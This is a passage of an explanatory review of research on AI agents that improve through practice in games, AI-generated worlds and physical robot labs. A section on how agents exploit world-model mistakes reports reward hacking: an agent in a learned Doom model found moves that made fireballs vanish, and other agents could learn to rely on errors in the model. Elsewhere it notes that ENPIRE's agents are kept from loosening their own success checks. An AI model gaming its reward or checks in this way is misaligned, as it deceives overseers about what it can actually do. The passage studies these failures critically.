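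The agent used Gemma 4 to propose tasks based on what was on the screen, attempt them and judge whether each attempt had succeeded. It repeated the tasks it had judged complete, starting from slightly different positions. The researchers then trained a model to copy the attempts that Gemma had judged successful.

Average task completion fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. In Pokémon Crystal, a game the agent hadn't practised, it fell from 36% to 4%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that Gemma was bad at judging whether it had completed a task, so the model learned to copy failures. They didn't test this explanation. The fall was always larger in the games the agent hadn't practised, which suggests that the model had also learned habits that suited only the games it knew.

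This doesn't contradict the SIMA Team's results. SIMA 2 had trained on a large amount of human play before it started practising, and the team had adjusted its judge to match human preferences. Gemma had neither advantage. But the experiment shows that this kind of loop can do serious damage, which might be hard to notice if the only measure is the model's own ratings of its attempts.

A method that left Gemma's weights unchanged did slightly better. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had seen, then had Gemma write a guide from the most surprising recordings and consult it during the test. Success rose from 72% to 88% in Bomberman Pocket but fell by at least a quarter in both Deja Vu games, and the average rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 49.3% of the tasks without any practice. Switching to a better model therefore helped more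 than any of the practice methods, and the strongest models of late 2026, which the researchers didn't test, may do better still.

They also found that prior knowledge can easily be mistaken for learning. Their agent quickly got its first Pokémon in Pokémon Red, but its first subgoal mentioned a scene with Professor Oak that it hadn't yet encountered, because the model already knew the game. In Pokémon Brown, a little-known fan-made version, the agent never looked beyond the starting town in its first 100 steps and never got a Pokémon. An obscure or newly made game would therefore be a harder test of SIMA 2's loop than ASKA was.

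### Can practice replace human play altogether?

SIMA 2's experiments can't show whether this is possible, because every version of the agent had learned from people first. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had learned from people first with agents that hadn't. They built 16 simple games that exercise common skills such as aiming, driving and dodging, and used code rather than a model to keep score. A nine-billion-parameter agent practised in these games and then attempted tasks in Minecraft.

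On 100 Minecraft tasks, an agent that first learned from recordings of people playing succeeded 51.7% of the time. An agent that learned only through practice succeeded 16.7% of the time and had trouble coordinating its controls, though it might have caught up with much more practice. The recordings totaled 16.4 hours across 172 games, so a small amount of human play made a large difference.

On the full set of 300 tasks, practice raised the agent's success rate from 10.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from combat, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. Success at harvesting rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%, presumably because five of the 16 practice games were about fighting and none was about chopping wood or mining. Ouyang and colleagues kept Minecraft out of the practice games, but it wasn't wholly new to the agent because some of their recordings came from a Minecraft data set.

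An agent may not need people to provide its demonstrations. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), AI coding agents build small games and write scripts that play them well. The scripts can read the exact position of every enemy from the game's internal data. A model then trained on 150 hours of this scripted play, learning to reproduce the key presses from the screen alone. It outperformed agents that had learned from thousands of hours of human play. This approach couldn't produce demonstrations of ASKA because it needs a game whose code the script can read, but skills learned elsewhere might carry over.

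*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't need recorded key presses. A planner generates a short video of what should happen next, and a second model works out which actions would produce it. The second model may start by acting at random in Minecraft, and it learns from its own play without any reward. It was as good at getting early-game items as a version trained on labelled actions. But the planner was presumably trained on videos of people doing things like chopping down trees, so the method still depends on human demonstrations, even if they don't include key presses.

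### A rival that doesn't practise

*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent that, like Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing one game, Genshin Impact, and then on smaller sets of recordings with instructions and written reasoning. The agent finished the first act of the game's story in 56 minutes, while new players took 78 minutes on average and experts 53.

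The researchers then tried Lumine in other games without any further training:

| Game | What Lumine did | Lumine's time | New players' average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wuthering Waves | Finished the first two main missions | 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Finished the first chapter and reached the next planet | 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Moved and fought, but couldn't complete longer tasks | – | – |

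Lumine shows how far an agent can get in a new game without practising it. Wuthering Waves came out after the cutoff for the base model's training data, so that data probably contained nothing about the game. Still, these games show the player where to go next with an on-screen marker, so Lumine seldom had to decide what to do. We also can't rank it against SIMA 2, because the two teams used different games and tasks.

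Lumine's mistakes in Honkai: Star Rail show what practice might add. Characters in that game can't jump, but Lumine had learned to jump in Genshin Impact and kept trying to cross gaps that way. Sometimes it took another route, but more often it went back to the same gap. A person would learn from this quickly, but Lumine's weights don't change during play and it keeps only the last four seconds of video. The researchers name reinforcement learning during play as future work, partly because an agent that only imitates recorded players is unlikely to surpass them.

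### What the training cost, and what it left unsolved

Training a general model on key presses can make it worse at other things. The SIMA Team mixed ordinary text and images into the training data to limit this, then tested SIMA 2 on code, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The table gives the change relative to the original Gemini model's score:

| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
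| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had answered 60% of the science questions correctly, a relative loss of 19.5% would bring it down to about 48%. Losing a fifth is a lot for an agent that depends on reasoning to understand its instructions. The team calls these losses minor, which is fair in comparison with some other game agents that lose most of their general ability. Player-1 did better, as its scores on tests of text and images stayed within about 1.4 percentage points of the original models' and its code scores rose.

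The SIMA Team's table covers training on the original games but not the later practice in ASKA, so it doesn't show whether practising one game for a long time makes an agent worse at the others. This matters for an agent meant to keep learning, because it could forget earlier skills each time it trains in a new world.

The team reports other limits too. SIMA 2 struggles with long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached its goal. Its memory of recent events is short because reading a longer history would make it too slow to play in real time. It also still has difficulty with precise control and with understanding complicated 3D scenes. Practice might improve the agent's control, but it is less likely to extend its memory, which was deliberately kept short for speed.

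In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the version Google DeepMind described. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) sets out a research programme with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. The goal is agents that learn new skills without losing old ones, remember far more than fits into a model's input, and plan over weeks, months or years. The agents will start in an offline copy of the game, away from its players.

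## What can agents learn in worlds generated by AI?

ASKA has a limited number of things to find, craft and build, so an agent that keeps practising there will eventually run out of new ones. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote in its announcement of the world model Genie 2 that a shortage of rich and varied environments had traditionally held back the training of general embodied agents. Researchers have therefore tried to generate the environments as well as the tasks.

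| How the system makes a new world | What keeps track of the world | Examples | What limits the variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It changes the settings of an existing simulator | The simulator | POET, XLand | The settings that engineers provided |
| A language model writes code for a simulator | The simulator | OMNI-EPIC, The Trinity | What the simulator can represent and the model can program |
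| A neural network predicts each frame | The network, from recent frames | Genie 4, Dreamer 4 | What the training videos contain |

### Changing a simulator's settings

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps and the height of its stumps. POET starts with one walker on easy ground and repeats a loop:

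1. Train each walker on its own course for a while.
2. Copy the courses whose walkers are doing well, with small random changes to the numbers.
3. Discard any new course that is too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and prefer those that least resemble earlier courses.
4. Try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace a walker wherever another one does better.

The swaps in the last step helped a great deal. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knee. Its copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them, and when it returned to flat ground it outperformed the shuffler. New walkers failed when the researchers trained them on the hardest courses that POET had produced and solved, whether directly or through a curriculum that led gradually to the same obstacles.

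DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated tasks in a three-dimensional world by varying the terrain, the objects, the other players and the goal, such as putting one object near another. It kept tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. After training on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, the agents could make some progress on every generated test task except a handful that people couldn't do either.

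In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team gave an XLand agent a longer memory and several tries at each task. Some tasks had hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch, so the agent had to experiment on its early tries to do well on later ones. Because it had learned how to find things out, it adapted to unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people, without any change to its weights.

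As Samvelyan's laser-tag and racing agents improved, the generated arenas gained more walls and the tracks more sharp turns. To see whether this kind of practice prepares agents for worlds designed by people, Samvelyan tested them on human-made arenas and Formula 1 circuits they had not trained on.

POET will never produce a course with a ladder, however long it runs, because it has no setting for one. A later version could generate more varied ground, but engineers still had to decide what a course was made of.

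### Having a language model write the simulator

OMNI-EPIC avoids this limit by having a language model write each environment as a program. The model reads related tasks from the archive, including ones the agent failed, and describes a new task in words. It then writes Python code that places the objects in a physics simulator, calculates the reward and checks for success. If the task passes the system's check that it is interesting, a reinforcement-learning agent trains on it. When the agent fails, the model can write an easier version.

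The system produced tasks as different as crossing moving platforms, kicking a ball and tidying up. Its tasks were more varied than those from versions without the archive or without the check for interest. The physics simulator still limits which tasks are possible. A language model can write "build a campfire", but a simulator of rigid objects has no fire, so the program would need to fake it.

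Programs also contain bugs, and an agent can't learn much from a world where it can't finish the task. *The Trinity* describes a system that checks each new world before agents practise in it, testing whether the program runs, draws the scene correctly and recognises a completed task. The worlds leave out realistic graphics and keep only the decisions that the real tasks require. The system also withholds the layouts and solutions of the test tasks so that an agent can't memorise them.

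Practice in these worlds raised average scores by 34 points on 28 sets of training tasks and by 26 points on 18 sets that the system had not used. The system improves only the software around the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The 18 sets include two real-world embodied tasks, but most of the others involve no robot, so the average gain is weak evidence about embodied agents.

### Predicting the world one frame at a time

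In a conventional simulator, a campfire is an entry in memory, with a position and a record of whether it is lit. The software draws the fire from that entry whenever the agent looks at it. A frame-predicting world model has no such entry. It generates the next image from the images and actions before it:

zₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | zₜ₋ₖ, …, zₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ)

Here z is a compressed frame, a is an action such as a key press, and k is the number of earlier frames the model can use. The agent uses the new frame to pick another action, and the model predicts again.

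The world model in Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built to imitate Minecraft, learned to do this by removing noise. During training, the researchers mixed each compressed frame z with random noise:

z̃ = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · z

The model learns to recover a clean frame, z, from a mixture of that frame and noise, using the earlier frames and the actions as context. During training, the mixture varies from pure noise (τ = 0) to the clean frame (τ = 1). To generate a new frame, the model starts with pure noise and cleans it up in four steps.

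Speed is a large part of the difficulty. An early version that took 64 steps per frame ran at 0.8 frames per second on a single chip. Cutting this to four steps made it 11 times faster, but nearly tripled its score on a standard measure of how much the output differs from real video. Training the network to take large steps, along with other changes, brought the score well below its original level and raised the speed to 21 frames per second, just above Minecraft's own rate of 20 updates per second.

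A world model can learn mostly from video with no record of key presses. When Hafner and colleagues gave their model 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but the actions for only 100 of them, those actions improved its accuracy at least 85% as much as the full set would have. In another test, they gave it actions for Minecraft's ordinary world but only video of the game's two other dimensions, and it still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well. Developers could therefore train world models on the huge amount of video on the internet, most of which has no record of key presses.

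Errors accumulate because each predicted frame becomes an input for the next. If the model draws an extra log on a campfire, the following frames will probably keep it. A frame with several mistakes also looks less like the training videos, so the model predicts the next frame less accurately.

Suppose each frame has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake. At 24 frames per second, a minute has 1,440 frames, and the chance that it has no such mistake is 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 87%. Over ten minutes, the chance falls to about 24%. The model therefore has to be extremely accurate on each frame before an agent can practise a long task in it.

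Limited memory causes a different kind of error. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video. If the agent lights a campfire, turns away and comes back 15 seconds later, the model no longer has any image of the fire, so the fire may be missing from the video it generates.

Hafner and colleagues reduced the buildup of errors by training the network to predict the clean frame directly, since the usual target left subtle flaws that accumulated. They also added a little noise to past frames when running the model, so that it relied less on their exact details. Neither change helps with forgetting.

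### What Genie 4 does

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many kinds of world, not just one game. Genie 2's worlds were supposed to last up to a minute, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that the model often began to hallucinate much sooner. Its successor, Genie 3, ran in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about one minute. The agent SIMA 2 practised in city streets generated by Genie 3 and then did better in countryside generated by the same model.

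Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 4, the newest version of Genie, on 27 October. A user describes a scene or supplies an image, moves through the scene with a keyboard and mouse, and can type changes, such as rain or a new character, while it runs. The model also generates sound. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, another model, Gemini Omni, helps the scenes look and behave like the real world, and other Gemini models interpret prompts and plan sequences of events.

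According to the page, a session lasts "around a minute of continuous interaction", and visual details and the permanence of objects can drift. The drift is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That comparison makes sense only if it refers to memory, since Genie 3 could run for several minutes. Either figure is far too short for an agent to practise a task like building a shelter, which took SIMA 2 an hour.

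Viewers have noticed some of this drift in the company's own videos. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects their reports of a square castle tower that became round and a bareheaded motorcyclist who was later wearing a helmet. These are casual observations of a few clips, and nobody has published a measured error rate. Popular AI suggests a simple way to measure one by putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and coming back to check whether it is still there.

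Google DeepMind lists the training of agents such as SIMA among Genie 4's future applications and describes its work with robots as early exploration. In its robot example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. The company calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

That seems premature. Genie 4 generates a robot carrying out each step because the caption describes it doing so, and no separate policy chooses how to move the arm in the example. This could help show what a plan would look like, but it doesn't test whether a robot could carry out the plan. A test would require the model to receive motor commands and predict their results, including a dropped cup when the grip is wrong.

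### From an imagined Minecraft to the actual game

Tests of Dreamer 4 showed that skills can carry over from a learned world to a game. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), taught itself to find diamonds by playing the actual game, without human data or a specially designed curriculum. Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction because a half-trained robot can do damage.

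They trained the agent in three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft.
2. The same network learned to copy the players' actions and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as collecting wood.
3. The agent practised inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chose actions, the model predicted the frames and rewards, and training made the more successful actions more likely.

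The researchers then ran the agent in the actual game 1,000 times. Each run lasted an hour and started in a random world with an empty inventory. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of runs and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only copied the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of runs.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imagined practice, because Dreamer 4 also began with a different network. A better comparison is Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice. The practice raised its success rates and made it faster, with larger gains on harder items. So the agent learned something in the model that was useful outside it.

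The agent's 0.7% success rate is also still low. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond, so it didn't choose its own goals. The learned world was also a copy of the game used for the test, so the result doesn't show that practice in one of Genie's invented worlds would help in Minecraft, still less in a real kitchen.

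Genie 3 would have been poorly suited to this experiment. Hafner and colleagues note that it accepts only camera movements and a single general "interact" button, which aren't enough to use a crafting menu.

### How an agent exploits a world model's mistakes

An agent practising in a world model is rewarded for the outcomes the model predicts, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors. This is a form of reward hacking in which the error is in the environment rather than in the judge that scores the agent. For example, if the agent is rewarded for lighting fires and the model wrongly predicts that jumping beside wood ignites it, the agent will learn to jump. Nothing in the imagined world will correct this habit, and it will fail in any world where fires need a spark.

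In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the game Doom, then tested it in the actual game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survived, out of a possible 2,100. "Temperature" controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions.

| Temperature during training | Average score in the learned world | Average score in the actual game |
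| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned world hardly ever fired, and the agent found movements that made fireballs vanish as they formed. It survived almost to the end in the learned world, but in the actual game it scored slightly below the 210 of an agent acting at random. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made these flaws harder to exploit, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the learned world needlessly difficult.

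Agents can also exploit errors subtler than vanishing fireballs. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the model will overrate the plan that looks best by about 12.5 points, or by about 19 if there are 10,000 plans. The more thoroughly an agent searches a world model, the more likely it is to choose a plan because of an error.

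Dreamer 4's training includes several precautions against inaccurate predictions by the world model. The penalty for departing from the players' behaviour keeps the agent mostly in situations that the recordings cover, where the model is more accurate. The researchers also trained the model's predictions on a random sample of the recordings, because a model trained mainly on successful attempts might learn to predict that attempts nearly always succeed. They also prevented the task from influencing the predicted frames. Recordings labelled "diamond" tend to end with a diamond, so the model could otherwise predict one whatever the agent did.

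Genie 3 has the last of these safeguards, since it receives the agent's actions but not its goal. Developers would have to be more careful with Genie 4. Gangwar reports that its Gemini guide breaks a prompt's goal into steps and monitors the scene to keep them on track. This is useful for film-makers, but giving the guide the task of an agent in training would be harmful, because the world might then help the agent succeed.

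Some errors in generated worlds come from what the model has seen people build. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several learned copies of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, another model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. An agent rewarded for building a wall in Oasis could therefore learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

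The most reliable correction is to let the agent act in the world it is meant for and retrain the model on what happens. The earlier Dreamer worked this way. If it had learned to jump beside the wood, the next hour of actual play would have shown that the wood didn't burn. Dreamer 4 omits this correction for safety.

### Learned worlds or physics simulators?

A conventional physics simulator calculates motion from equations that engineers wrote, whereas a learned world predicts it from video. In the 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder writes that reinforcement learning for robots will succeed in conventional simulators. Vedder proposes copying a real scene into a simulator, letting the robot's policy practise there, and putting the improved policy back on the robot.

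The argument starts from the history of language models, which first learned to imitate text and were confidently wrong about many things. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them much more reliable. Vedder thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage, and that people can't make them reliable by correcting them by hand on every new task. Robots therefore need reinforcement learning too, and an environment to do it in.

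This supports practice in some simulated world, but it doesn't settle which kind. Conventional simulators keep track of where everything is, so a task can last for hours. They can restore exactly the same scene, which lets developers compare two policies fairly. They can also report whether a task succeeded, such as putting a peg in a hole, so the system doesn't need a fallible judge to watch a video. Vedder notes that nothing forces a model trained only by watching to learn what causes what. This criticism of imitation also applies to world models, which learn mainly by watching. For example, people in recordings rarely try to light a fire with a fish, so a world model has little basis for predicting what would happen.

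The measured results also favour conventional simulators so far. Skills learned in a simulator transferred to real machines for both the racing drones and the robot arm that practised on Alice's scenes. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of Dreamer 4's world model on robot videos, and people could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects and flip a bowl. They didn't report training a policy inside that model and running it on a real robot.

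The main reply is that conventional simulators lack variety, because somebody has to model each object and room, and cloth, liquids and food are hard to simulate accurately. Genie can produce a snowy or flooded street from a sentence, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that changing a world while it runs gives agents practice with unexpected situations. Agents can also exploit conventional simulators, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they used a quirk in ordinary physics software to ride on boxes.

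Learned worlds can also be accurate when their purpose is narrow. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues had a four-legged robot build a world model of its own movements as it moved. By practising in that model, the robot learned to get up off its back and walk in about an hour, without a physics simulator. But it also kept collecting real experience throughout, a source of correction that Genie's worlds lack.

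Language models have weakened the argument that learned worlds are needed for variety. Alice, OMNI-EPIC and The Trinity all produce new scenes by writing code, and a simulator then keeps track of the objects. A person can also read the code and fix a physics bug once, while a learned world's mistakes may differ from one run to the next. Vedder's position therefore seems stronger at present for skills that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug. Learned worlds look more promising for navigating unfamiliar places, where appearance matters more than exact forces and a task can be finished within a minute.

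Generated worlds may also be useful sooner for testing agents than for training them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using them to evaluate agents and find their weaknesses. A finished policy doesn't adapt to the world model's mistakes, so those mistakes are less likely to inflate its score than during training. A developer could test a household robot's policy in thousands of generated kitchens, then recreate the failures with real objects to find out which were caused by the policy and which by the world model.

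## Does self-improvement work on physical robots?

Physical robots have improved through practice in several laboratory studies, often raising their success rate from about 50% to between 70% and 90%. The tasks were narrow, though, and people did much of the work that a reader might expect a self-improving robot to do itself. Practice is also slower than in simulation, where a robot that drops a cup can start again at once, because in a real kitchen someone has to clean up first.

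### What a physical body adds

Physical trials are slow. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot made 456 attempts in a six-hour run, about one every 47 seconds. Gaven and colleagues' agent made 500,000 attempts in its text world, which would take this robot about nine months of working day and night.

The physical world is also less consistent than a simulator. Motors and grippers wear, and friction varies from one trial to the next. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three coding agents to write programs that push a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with a real robot.

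After a robot attempts a task, the objects are often in the wrong place for the next attempt. In a game, software can restore the scene instantly, but in a laboratory a person usually does it by hand. Robots could learn to do this themselves, but Fang and colleagues point out that a robot able to restore any scene might already have most of the skill it is meant to learn. Retrieving objects from odd places can be harder than the original task.

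Mistakes can also cause damage. Xiao and colleagues confine the robot to a safe range of positions and movements. They immediately end any attempt that leaves this range and count it as a failure. Fang and colleagues keep the robot's original policy unchanged and train a small second network to adjust its movements within fixed limits. The adjustments start at zero, so the robot at first behaves as it did before, and the limits restrict how much bad training can change its behaviour.

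### Turning "how many steps are left?" into a reward

Robots that practise many tasks need a reward for each one, and engineers can't easily write them all. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues get the reward from human demonstrations instead. They did the work at Google DeepMind and finished it in April 2024.

They trained a vision-language model on the demonstrations in two ways. It learned to imitate the person's next action, and it learned to predict how many steps remained until the person reached the goal. Each recording already contains the answer to the second question, so nobody has to label anything extra. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from the current view o to the goal g, the reward for an action is

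rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

Suppose the robot has to push a blue cube to a green star. If a push lowers the estimate from 30 steps remaining to 28, the reward is 2. If the cube then slides away and the estimate rises to 35, the reward is −7. The robot gets feedback on every movement, unlike an agent that scores 0 until it happens to light a campfire. When the estimate becomes very small, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

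Without discounting, the rewards in an attempt add up to the total fall in the estimate, so the robot gains nothing by pushing the cube back and forth. The researchers do discount later rewards, by a factor of 0.9 per step. In a long attempt, alternating between one step closer and one step back is worth about 0.5, but moving one step closer every time is worth about 10.

The estimate is of how long the people in the recordings would take to finish, not how long the robot would. Training therefore steers the robot towards situations from which those people finished quickly, and the robot can become more efficient than they were. A frozen copy of the model supplies the rewards, so the policy can't change how it is scored as it learns. But the model's estimates may be wrong for kinds of failure that don't appear in the recordings.

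The main real-world test used robots that push coloured blocks around a board. Three or four of them practised for about 20 hours over five days, and their success rate rose from about 62% to about 88%. One person watched all of them and reset a station when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for a few minutes. Using 80% of the human demonstrations instead of 20% barely changed the success rate before practice, whereas practice added about 25 percentage points with only about 3% more episodes.

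The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. A banana tends to spin when the robot pushes it off-centre. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push at the middle or the tips. This motor skill is new but modest, and the robots had already practised with blocks.

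These success rates appear to come from the same learned detector that ended the attempts, so the detector's errors could explain some of the rise. Success could also fall if training continued past the peak, and the researchers conclude that the method needs a better rule for when to stop training.

### Practising whatever the scene allows

Fang and colleagues' system, FIND, mostly avoids resets by treating the result of one attempt as the start of the next. Once the robot has put a cube into a bowl, for example, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model looks at the workspace and determines which tasks from a list are possible. The system then chooses among those tasks, giving each one the weight

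w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at the task. The small number ε keeps tasks that the robot has mastered in the rotation, so the system can notice if the robot gets worse at them. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it will practise them with probabilities of about 7%, 36% and 57%.

Unlike learnability, p(1 − p), this rule gives the most weight to tasks the robot always fails. That makes sense only because Fang and colleagues assume the robot already has some skill at every task on the list. The paper's title is a little misleading, since the robot looks for what it does badly among eight tasks that people chose.

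After each attempt, the vision-language model compares photographs from before and after and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. In a separate check by people, the robot's overall success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People gave no rewards during the six-hour run, but they had to step in to fix the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. FIND greatly reduces the need for resets, but this robot still could not be left to practise overnight.

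### Working out what the robot should have done

A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not which action would have worked. In many systems, an expert watches the robot and takes over to demonstrate the right movement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the corrections with a method called DGAC, for "dynamics-guided action correction". It uses a dynamics model, which predicts the result of an action, and a value model, which estimates progress towards success. Both first learned from videos of people handling objects. For a moment in a failed attempt, DGAC works as follows:

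1. It finds a similar-looking moment, about as far along, in a successful attempt.
2. It generates several alternative actions for the failed attempt, steering them towards what worked in the successful one.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each alternative.
4. The value model scores the predictions, and the policy trains on the action with the best score.

The robot doesn't have to carry out the alternatives, which saves a lot of time and avoids repeating the failure. Across seven tasks on two kinds of robot, average success rose from 40% to 81%. The robots needed 25 human demonstrations per task, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts.

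The 40% comes from a policy that had only the demonstrations, so it isn't the best baseline. On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested other ways of learning from the same number of practice attempts:

| What the policy learned from | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| Demonstrations and practice, without corrections | 61.3% |
| The same, plus attempts imagined by a video world model | 76.0% |
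| Demonstrations and practice, with DGAC's corrections | 85.3% |

Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from practice without any corrections. DGAC's lead over that method is large, but its lead over the imagined attempts could be partly luck, because each figure comes from only 75 trials.

The researchers also tested the corrections directly by returning the robot to 30 situations where it had failed. It recovered in 63% of them with the highest-scoring action and in 3% with the lowest-scoring one. Choosing the right correction matters, since a policy trained on randomly chosen alternatives did worse than one trained without any.

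Eight of the 37 failed attempts that people examined could not be corrected, because the robot had changed the scene so much that it could no longer complete the task. DGAC rejected most moments from these attempts, but those it accepted made up about 7% of the corrections it trained on. DGAC also required more routine human work than FIND, because people reset the scenes and labelled every attempt as a success or failure.

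Another way to learn from a failure is to rebuild it in a simulator, much as Vedder proposed. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the tabletop where a robot failed, trains the policy there with reinforcement learning, and returns the improved policy to the robot. New failures supply the next scenes to rebuild.

### Giving coding agents the whole experiment

In the studies so far, researchers designed the training method. Xiao and colleagues' system, ENPIRE, lets coding agents choose and rewrite the method. The tasks included inserting pins into four-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in its slot, and cutting a zip tie.

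People take part mainly in a preparatory stage. They record a few minutes of successes and failures, specify how accurate and fast the success check must be, and assess the agents' work. The agents use this input to write code that keeps the robot within safe limits, resets the scene and checks the result. The check for pin insertion, for example, combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agents can't change this code afterwards, so they can't raise their scores by loosening the check.

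The agents then work without human help. They read research papers, form hypotheses, edit the training code, run the robot and study the logs. They may write a control program, train a neural network or combine the two. When several agents work in parallel, each with its own robot, they share code and copy what has worked for the others.

Xiao and colleagues report a success rate of 99%, but they count a trial as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeds on about 40% of single tries would reach 99%. They aren't independent, because the robot can respond to its previous failure, and the researchers argue that such recovery is part of being reliable. Their argument is reasonable when a pin misses its hole, but not when the first mistake breaks something.

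The reset code also performs part of the task. Before each attempt to insert a pin, it picks up the pin and holds it above the hole, so the policy practises only the insertion, which is the hardest part. This is a sensible use of scarce robot time, but it means the success rate covers only the insertion, not the whole task.

The agents' target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing any given run of 50, and an agent that keeps testing gets many chances. So reaching the target shows that a policy is good, but is weak evidence that its success rate is 99% rather than 95%.

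More robots made the search faster but less efficient. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two, so total robot time rose from about five hours to 16. The time for pin insertion fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Agents in larger groups spent more of their time reading one another's work while their robots stood idle, and the cost of running the language models grew faster than the number of robots.

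### Improving without changing the weights

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that changing a robot's weights requires demonstrations, robot experience or training compute for every task. For this reason, some researchers improve only the robot's notes or programs. The distinction between the two approaches isn't always clear. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* lists ENPIRE among the methods that change weights, while the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) groups it with robots that write their own skills. Both classifications are reasonable because ENPIRE's agents can do either.

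Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, tested the approach with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The model controlled a two-armed robot one motion command at a time. Their system, LEXP, adds a planner and a component that writes down lessons. Each lesson includes the situations where it applies, the evidence for it and its limitations. When a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the system follows the cameras.

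The robot tried 12 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 2 of 36 trials without any record of its earlier actions, in 19 with a record of its actions and their results, and in 23 with LEXP. By far the largest improvement came from giving the model a record of what it had just tried, which is closer to short-term memory than to self-improvement. The benefit also depended on the model. On three tasks with small objects, a record raised Astra's score from 0 of 9 to 8 of 9, but Sol 5.6's fell from 1 to 0.

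The difference between 19 and 23 successes is small enough to be chance. All of it came from three tasks: moving bread with tongs, sorting rubbish from toiletries, and searching drawers. On these, LEXP succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, compared with 3 of 9 for the record alone. On the other nine tasks, each version succeeded in 16 of 27 trials. When the researchers removed the stored lessons but kept the rest of LEXP, the score on the three tasks fell back to 3 of 9, so the lessons may well help with long tasks. No version managed to sweep or fold a towel.

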